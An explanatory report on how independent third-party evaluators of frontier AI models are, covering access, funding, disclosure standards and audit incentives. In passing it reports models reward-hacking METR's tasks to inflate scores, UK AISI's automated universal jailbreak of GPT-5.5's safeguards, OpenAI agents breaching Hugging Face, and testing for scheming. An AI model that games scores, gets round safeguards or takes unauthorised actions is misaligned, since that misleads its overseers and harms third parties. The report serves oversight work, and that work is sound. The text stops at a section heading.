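# Independence and public disclosure in third-party evaluations of frontier AI risks

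## What is a third-party evaluation of a frontier model, and why is it wanted?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer, the company that trains it and controls access to it, tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer also tests for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that developers and users did not intend, and for weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse. A third-party evaluation is this kind of work done by an organisation outside the developer, which may be a non-profit, a company or a government institute. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but an outside organisation needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or read the developer's internal records. The disputes about independence and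 disclosure start with this need for consent.

### How developers test their own models

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, companies typically assess a model's risks in two stages. Company staff first test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with developing a chemical or biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. The same company therefore sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

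Outsiders learn about this work mainly from two kinds of document. A system card comes out with a new model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic argument about how much risk a developer's models pose, including from their use inside the company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans one every three to six months, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

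Readers have good reason to discount what a company writes about its own tests. The company knows far more about them than readers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, and that a reader cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. The company also gains from a good result, because a bad one can delay a release. The same paper describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the AI-evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Even honest staff can miss problems, because people who have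 spent months on a model tend to share assumptions about how it can fail, and an outsider may not share them.

Outside evaluators may have no stake in the release, but they usually know much less about the model and have a fraction of the developer's staff, computing power and specialised tools. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats outside work as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement. As an industry body, the Forum has an interest in holding that view, but the point about outsiders' limited knowledge is fair.

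Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why a developer should not simply publish everything and let readers judge for themselves: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The remaining option is for an outsider to examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. Readers who cannot check the evidence then have to trust the evaluator, so the evaluation's value depends on whether the evaluator was free to examine the evidence and report on it.

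There is some evidence that outsiders find problems that insiders missed. Brundage and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States who identified safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports a different benefit. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the model, and it changed the method after their comments. Both examples are successes, and the second comes from the company concerned. They show that outside work can help, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

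### Who the evaluators are and what they do

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Five names recur:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and reviews developers' risk reports.
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, that is, for signs that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.
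- Transluce is a research non-profit that has agreed to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models before release and attacks their safeguards.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of governments that includes Britain and the United States. Governments therefore want these evaluations partly so that people will use the technology.

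Evaluators do roughly four kinds of work. The most familiar is testing a model by setting it tasks and scoring the results. METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a human would need) that the model can complete at a given level of reliability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had got credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring. When METR counted only the successes without reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Both estimates came from the same runs, and the difference depended on a judgement about which successes should count.

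Testing a model's safeguards is different from testing its capabilities. Capability evaluators often ask for a version of the model with its protections lowered, as OpenAI (2026) explained in a note on outside cyber tests, so a high score does not mean that an ordinary customer could get the same help. In a safeguard test, evaluators leave the protections on and try to get past them. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that works across many requests. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that kept reapplying the pattern throughout the exchange, and they obtained prohibited hacking content across the malicious queries that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

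An evaluator can also review the developer's risk argument. The reviewer reads the developer's case, often with confidential supporting material, and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This may involve no new tests. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later report in the same series, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. More ambitiously, an evaluator can write its own risk assessment, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report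 (February to March 2026)*, using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The last kind of work is investigating an incident after it has happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that outside evaluators investigated afterwards. A benchmark score is of little use here, because the investigator has to work out what the agents did and why nobody stopped them. That requires logs and probably interviews with staff, and the developer controls access to nearly all of these.

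### Evaluation and audit

People commonly use "third-party evaluation" for all four kinds of work. Brundage and colleagues use stricter terms. They define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, while verification checks whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, that gives assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a relevant standard. METR's 6-hour estimate for GPT-5.4 is an evaluation, and it has no pass mark. Checking whether a developer had run every test that its published safety policy requires before release would be an audit.

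The difference matters because readers may take "independently evaluated" to mean "passed". Financial auditors face the same problem, since the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. The gap may be wider in AI, where there is less agreement about what standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not exist at the end of 2025. Somewhat inconsistently, they also count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The levels rise as the auditor relies less on what the company asserts, and at the highest level the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which nobody can yet do. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing, and several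 of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that carry out such assessments.

### From informal pilots to a public demand

The practice began informally. In the first half of 2023 METR, then known as ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. It received several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), which might have revealed more of its capabilities. Under a confidentiality agreement, METR had no right to make its findings public, and there was no formal expectation that they would affect the release. METR later said it should not be regarded as having audited either model, and described the exercises as informal pilots or research collaborations. In 2024 critics complained that developers hardly used outside evaluators.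 METR appeared to have had no special access since those first tests, and the critics could at first find only one recent case of access before release, which was limited access that Google DeepMind gave the UK institute. They had overlooked some outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks. Anthropic said that working with METR had taken a good deal of scientific and engineering support.

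By 2025 outside testing had become a regular part of major releases at some companies. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. But such tests usually took place shortly before launch, when the model was nearly finished. After the Hugging Face breach and the other incidents of 2026, this looked like a serious flaw. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught behaviour that arose much earlier in development. In September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking all frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company and examine its practices and serious incidents as well as its models. The Forum is the evaluators'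 own industry group, so it has an interest in greater access, but Apollo's argument about timing does not depend on who makes it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since signed agreements that partly meet the letter's demand.

### Where a developer can influence the result

A developer may still influence an assessment that is called "external". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws on studies of early audits, many of which were hybrids in which the developer selected and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could veto the publication of negative results. These conditions can also favour quick, quantitative techniques over slower investigation. A developer can therefore influence the outcome through the choice of evaluator, the scope and access, the method, and the decision about what to publish.

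Most third-party evaluations are voluntary, so developers can choose their evaluators. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's last report can invite somebody else next time, and the evaluator knows this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and now a prominent critic of the industry, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Scope and access limit what even an honest evaluator can find. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and in the end got four days, NPR reported, citing the organisation's own disclosure. The depth of access matters as much as the time. Most evaluators have only "black-box"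 access, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot inspect its internal workings or training records. If they find nothing dangerous under these conditions, that is only weak evidence that the model poses no danger.

The effect of test methods on results is harder to see from outside. In one of UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved its performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. Whoever chooses the budget therefore influences the score. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex. This probably makes the models look more dangerous, so it is hard to call self-serving, but it is still a developer's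 advice on how to test its own product. A developer has even more influence when it asks outsiders to check its method instead of applying their own. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, on the grounds that few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure to run the experiments themselves.

A developer that controls publication can undermine a good evaluation. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require evaluators to get written approval before publishing, and they classify the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's own terms as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has let several evaluators publish critical detail, but readers cannot tell how many reports were never published. By contrast, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic's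 agreement of October 2026 lets METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

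## What makes an evaluator independent of the developer?

An evaluator that needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model is never wholly independent of that developer. Evaluators differ in how much this dependence affects their judgement and in how much outsiders know about it. Financial auditors, who also work inside the companies they judge, have dealt with the same problem for much longer and distinguish two senses of independence. Auditors are independent in fact if the client does not influence their judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no relationship likely to influence it.

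Auditors need the second sense because nobody can observe a judgement directly. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer may still report on it honestly, and one with no ties may soften a finding in the hope of a job. Rules on independence therefore mostly concern relationships, which outsiders can at least try to check. These rules will sometimes exclude honest people.

The two senses of independence diverged in METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the evaluators' industry group, says that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. That would worry an informed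 outsider, but in its companion review of the company's risk report, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence in fact. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two agreed about the catastrophic risk, which was probably the finding that mattered more to the company.

### Five threats to an evaluator's judgement

The international code of ethics for accountants lists five kinds of threat to an auditor's judgement: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. All five have close equivalents in AI evaluation.

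Self-interest means that the evaluator stands to gain or lose from the result. The job talks at Anthropic are an example, but the gain can also be less personal. METR relies on donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but developers give it access to their models and tokens to run them. METR also uses these for research and engineering, so it would lose something of value if a developer withdrew them.

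Self-review arises when people assess work they helped produce. Bak-Coleman points to a researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and is listed as a contributor in the GPT-4o system card. The researcher later co-authored a Transluce report on mental-health behaviour that evaluated GPT-4o. This may not strictly be self-review, because persuasion and mental health are different subjects, but a reader would want to know about it. A clearer case would be an evaluator who helped design a safeguard and was later asked to break it.

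Auditors face the advocacy threat when they take up a client's cause in public. An evaluator who had helped a developer persuade a regulator that its safeguards were adequate would find it awkward to report a year later that they had failed. An AI evaluator may also have a cause of its own. An organisation that campaigns for strict regulation has some interest in alarming results. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, tries to avoid this problem. It tells donors in *Support us* that it takes no stance on AI policy and does not lobby, though it may point out what a policy would do.

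Familiarity with a developer makes an evaluator too trusting. Embedded evaluation increases this risk because the evaluator's staff spend weeks beside the people whose work they are judging. Former employees of the developer may also be too sympathetic to it. Bak-Coleman notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies, credits a researcher who had recently left OpenAI. But former employees also know where to look for problems, which is partly why evaluators hire them.

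Intimidation is pressure on the evaluator, such as the threat of a lawsuit or of losing access, and it can be unintentional. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic, OpenAI and prospective evaluators have discussed having company employees observe embedded evaluation teams. This is meant to prevent leaks of intellectual property, but evaluators may be slower to pursue an awkward question while the company is watching.

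### Independent in one respect, dependent in another

"Independent" covers at least five matters: who owns and governs the evaluator, who funds it, what ties its staff have to the developer, who controls the method, and who controls publication. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

An evaluator's independence may depend partly on who owns and funds it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* describes Goodfire, an AI company that OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. It is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire's possible conflict of interest comes from a competitor of OpenAI, the company under assessment. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes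 that AI companies should have no seats on an evaluator's board and that no evaluator should depend on a single funder.

Evaluators have set themselves very different rules about money. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, caps revenue from for-profit developers, and from charities acting for them, at 10 per cent of its yearly total. It also promises, in *We are committed to transparency*, to disclose how much of its revenue comes from consulting. Transluce told prospective donors that it earned about 20 per cent of its funding and hoped to turn this revenue into a sustainable business. It said donations would allow it to put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflicted with it. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since Transluce's earned revenue may not all come from developers.

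An unpaid evaluator may still lack control over its method. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot inside OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Conversely, a paid contractor could have the "methodological independence" that the Frontier Model Forum counts among the benefits of outside assessment, if its contract let it choose the tests.

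Control of publication varies as much, even at one developer. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. METR, which had worked with Anthropic for years, could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the research speed-up, according to NDTV. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence" in its conclusions, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

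The right to publish may matter more to a report's readers than who owns or pays the evaluator. A firm paid by the developer but with an unconditional right to publish could tell the public more than an unpaid non-profit that needs the developer's approval. Ownership and money get the most attention, perhaps because outsiders can check them most easily.

### Three proposed standards

Evaluators and researchers have made three main attempts to say what independence requires.

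In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a voluntary standard with a checklist. Its central condition on independence, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, is that the developer under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". For conflicts of interest, the standard only requires the evaluator to clearly disclose any that are relevant. The checklist includes a question about whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors, and an evaluator must disclose any shares that a competitor holds in it. A competitor's stake therefore does not disqualify the evaluator, and Bak-Coleman argues that even control by a competitor would not breach the central condition.

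He also finds gaps in the employment question, which covers only jobs held at the time and so misses a pending job offer, a recent departure from the company or a finished consulting contract. No specific item covers shares held by an evaluator's sister. His criticism of the checklist is fair, but he may overstate it for the standard as a whole. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could reasonably cover a job offer, and an evaluator who didn't disclose one because the checklist doesn't mention it would be reading the standard very narrowly.

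The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, which has more than 200 signatories according to Transluce's *Governance*, applies to embedded evaluators and is stricter than AEF-1 in several places. Its signatories want no frontier AI company to own or govern an embedded evaluator. This rule also covers the developer's competitors, which closes one of the gaps in AEF-1. The signatories also want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies and to refuse any reward that depends on the findings, though an ordinary fee is acceptable. Evaluators should have full editorial control, and developers should be able to redact only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests.

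Much of the letter concerns the developer's conduct, because an evaluator cannot secure its independence alone. It says developers should give evaluators the access that their highly privileged employees have, bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where their conclusions differ. Developers should not retaliate against unflattering findings, and funding should continue after them. These demands are firm but loosely worded, since the letter does not define "significant" business, and a consultancy and its critics could easily disagree about what qualifies.

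In the third attempt, the January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial or political influence. Political influence matters for government institutes, which may have no financial tie to a developer but still work for ministers who want the industry to grow. The paper proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. Auditors would choose their methods and measures, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Audited companies could still pay their auditors, though the paper calls for urgent work on alternatives.

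Brundage and colleagues add a separate scale, the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit justifies:

- At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper treats this as the best of current practice and recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the company. It is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
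- AAL-3 and AAL-4 demand that the auditor take still less on trust. Neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

These levels grade the evidence, regardless of the auditor's ties to the company. A government laboratory with no commercial interest would reach only a low level if it had to work from a few documents that the company chose. A consultancy on a large fee could have deep access and strong evidence and still look compromised. The two are connected, though, because an auditor who cannot verify what the company asserts depends on the company for the facts, even without financial ties to it.

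| Proposal | Firm conditions | What disclosure can satisfy | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No organisational or financial control by the developer under evaluation | Competitors' shareholdings; other conflicts of interest | The evaluator completes the checklist; readers may test it |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | No ownership or governance by frontier companies; no other significant business with them; no reward that depends on findings; full editorial control; no retaliation | Remaining conflicts, which the evaluator must also reduce | Nobody yet |
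| Brundage and colleagues | Freedom from commercial and political influence; standard terms; cooling-off periods; the auditor's choice of method | No condition by disclosure alone; disclosure of financial relationships is itself mandatory | A proposed accreditation scheme and oversight body |

None of these conditions is binding. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1, and each adopter completes the checklist for itself. Transluce also founded and chairs the Forum, so it has a leading part in setting a standard it has adopted. Brundage and colleagues propose an outside body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. California has passed laws on standards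 for verification organisations and on a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The European Union's AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

### Where to set the bar

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, and that this can be a conflict of interest. Applied strictly, her objection would cover nearly every evaluator with access to unreleased models, paid or unpaid. A rule that excluded them all would leave only the government institutes and the people who test models already on sale. A milder rule against recent staff ties would still exclude many of the best-qualified people from an already small field, since working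 at a frontier company is the surest way to learn how one trains and tests its models.

A strict rule could instead apply only to the label "independent", so that organisations that fall short of full independence could keep testing models under a more modest name. METR did roughly this after its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that its priority was to develop the science of evaluations, and that it did not need to be an auditor for that. But governments and developers now want "independent" evaluations in particular, and if almost nobody qualifies, they will be tempted to lower the standard or ignore it.

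A loose rule carries a different risk. Suppose a consultancy earns a third of its revenue from one developer, has no shareholder in the industry and discloses the relationship. Whether it passes AEF-1 depends on whether a third of revenue amounts to "financial control", and the consultancy would probably say that it does not. Its report could then be called "independent", just like one by a charity that had never taken a developer's money. FAR.AI's 10 per cent cap is arbitrary, as any cap would be, but an outsider with access to the accounts could quickly check whether an evaluator meets it.

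The position between these two requires every evaluator to meet a minimum standard and fully disclose any remaining ties. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a reasonable test of this position. METR would meet most versions of the standard, since it took no payment and reached its own conclusions. It told readers that Anthropic had redaction rights and had used them heavily, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It appears to have disclosed the job talks as well, since Bak-Coleman's evidence for them is a link to METR's own section on process. If so, METR volunteered a fact that AEF-1's employment question did not require, and disclosure worked as intended when a critic promptly used that fact against METR.

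It worked less well for the researcher who had left OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, METR's checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report* doesn't mention the earlier job, and he found it on the researcher's personal website. Medical and scientific journals solve this with a look-back period. *PNAS* treats an author's competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission. In December 2026 that period would reach back to before GPT-4's release, so it would cover almost every move between a frontier developer and an evaluator that still matters. Disclosing these moves would add a few lines to each report. If evaluators instead excluded everyone who had made such a move in the past 48 months, they might struggle to staff their teams.

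### What disclosure does not cure

Readers who learn of a conflict of interest still do not know how to correct for it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The job talks might have biased that estimate, but even the direction of the bias is hard to determine, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and rapid progress could please investors but alarm regulators.

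Other fields handle conflicts of this kind by removing the person from the decision. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for doctors, let a panel member with a relevant commercial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Ties to a competitor's product count too. An evaluator could likewise let a colleague who is negotiating a job at the developer contribute their knowledge to a report without voting on its conclusions. It seems better to apply strict rules to individuals than to whole organisations, because a small field can more easily spare a few people from particular reports than it can spare METR or Apollo Research. The letter's demand that evaluators "disclose and mitigate" conflicts would allow such a rule, although the signatories did not spell one out.

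Ties that many evaluators share are harder to deal with. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that most of the Forum's twelve members belong to one network, connected to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and people who move between jobs. Much of the money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has long funded AI risk research. One of his examples is Guidelight, whose chief executive once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

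These organisations do not necessarily favour developers. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may well prefer evaluators who find danger, which would create a bias against the companies. The stronger argument is that shared funding and hiring reduce the variety of opinions. If several evaluators have the same donors and hire from the same few companies, a developer that brings in three of them may get less than three separate opinions, even when each has disclosed everything about itself.

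Disclosure helps least with evaluators' wish to be invited back, which Bak-Coleman also lists among the problems that AEF-1 cannot address. Every evaluator with non-public access has this interest, so readers would learn nothing about a particular report from a statement admitting it. Some measures could make the dependence worse. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators have discussed protecting trade secrets by barring staff embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would tie those staff more closely to a single developer. The letter's protections against retaliation would help if a developer sued an evaluator or cut off its funding mid-assessment, but they would not oblige the developer to invite the same evaluator again.

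## Can an evaluator be independent if the developer pays or picks it?

In most evaluations of unreleased models, the developer chooses the evaluator, sometimes pays it, and decides afterwards whether to invite it back. Each of these powers can bias the report in the developer's favour, even if nobody gives an instruction or does anything they would call dishonest.

### How bias arises without an instruction

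Paid evaluators hope for repeat work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" This worry can affect the report even if the evaluator falsifies nothing. An evaluation involves many small judgements, such as how long to keep trying a jailbreak or whether to call a gap in the safeguards "significant". The evaluator could reasonably decide most of them either way, and if they decide all of those in the client's favour, the report will read quite differently.

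The developer's choice among evaluators would cause bias even if no evaluator had that worry. Suppose five honest evaluators would put the same model's time horizon at 6, 8, 9, 11 and 13 hours, because they make different but defensible decisions about which successes count. A developer that wants a low number and knows their earlier work will hire the one that would report 6. The public then reads an honest report of 6 hours, although the five would have averaged 9.4. Over the years, the lenient evaluator also gets more work and experience than the strict ones, who may notice that its leniency is the reason.

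Unpaid evaluators may still depend on the developer for access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the highest work almost like employees. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio is therefore judging a document written by the company that will decide its future access, although it is sensible to start a new partner on limited terms and there is no sign that Anthropic meant this as pressure.

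### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on these incentives comes from industrial pollution. In Gujarat, India, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Even so, plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), well below the cost of taking the measurements.

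Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of them entered a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
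- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent the back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29 per cent of these audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because that looked more plausible than a spotless result. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Average pollution at the plants they audited then fell by 0.21 standard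 deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems, they still found that the same firm reported more truthfully about plants it had been assigned than about plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This matters for AI because people often defend an evaluator by pointing to the integrity of its staff.

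The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help an auditor get rehired, even with back-checks in place.

### How far the result carries over to AI

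The authors warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and there are good reasons to take that warning seriously for AI evaluations. A pollutant has a standard unit and a legal limit, and a second team can measure it again a few days later with the same equipment. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent for most of what they study. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by more than half when METR changed which successes counted, though nobody had misreported anything. A back-check could rerun the tests and would catch invented or careless results, but two honest teams might disagree by more than the bias the check was meant to detect. Paying evaluators for agreeing with the checker would also be risky, since they might learn to copy the checker's mistakes.

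Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could do roughly the same job. For some kinds of AI evaluation, only one or two organisations have the skills, so assigning evaluators at random would make little difference. The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant or cut off its electricity, which is presumably why plants cleaned up once auditors reported honestly. AI developers face no comparable penalty for most bad findings.

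AI evaluators, like the Gujarat auditors, seem likely to report differently on a client who can drop them. Any bias in AI evaluations is probably subtler, though, so the figure of 29 per cent should not be applied to them. Many of the auditors apparently skipped at least some measurements, whereas METR and Apollo Research publish detailed work that other experts can criticize.

Credit ratings are a closer match to AI risk evaluations in one respect, because a rating is a judgement about risk. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. They also cite a study by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams within a single agency.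 The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt products judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. These studies are observational, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but they suggest that the problem is not confined to cheap audits or easily measured quantities.

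### Free compute and fixed fees

METR is the usual example of an evaluator that refuses developers' money. It says it cannot even accept donations made by frontier-company employees or at their direction. Developers do give METR free tokens, which should be judged by how they are used. Tokens for testing a developer's own model are part of the access, much as a financial auditor doesn't pay to read the client's accounts. When METR uses them for other research, though, they are a gift of something developers normally sell.

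METR's critics are more concerned about its donors and staff. One critic, former White House AI adviser David Sacks, questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and employees, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Such a tie gives Anthropic no say over METR's findings, but a donor with a stake in the company could gain from mild ones. On payment, METR can fairly be called independent, though its case would be stronger if it paid for the tokens it uses for its own research or published their value.

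A specialist firm that charges developers is harder to judge, because its independence depends largely on the contract and the question it is asked to answer. The fee should be fixed and paid in advance, so that the developer cannot withhold it after an unfavorable draft. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required upfront payment. No single developer should provide a large part of the firm's income. With these terms in place, the fee is a tolerable problem if the firm runs a test that another team can repeat, such as whether a model can break into a particular practice network. It is much less tolerable if the firm gives an opinion on whether a developer's overall risk is acceptable, because another team could not easily show that the opinion was too generous. A paid firm can reasonably call the first kind of work independent, but someone other than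 the developer should choose the firm for the second kind.

### Accenture at Anthropic

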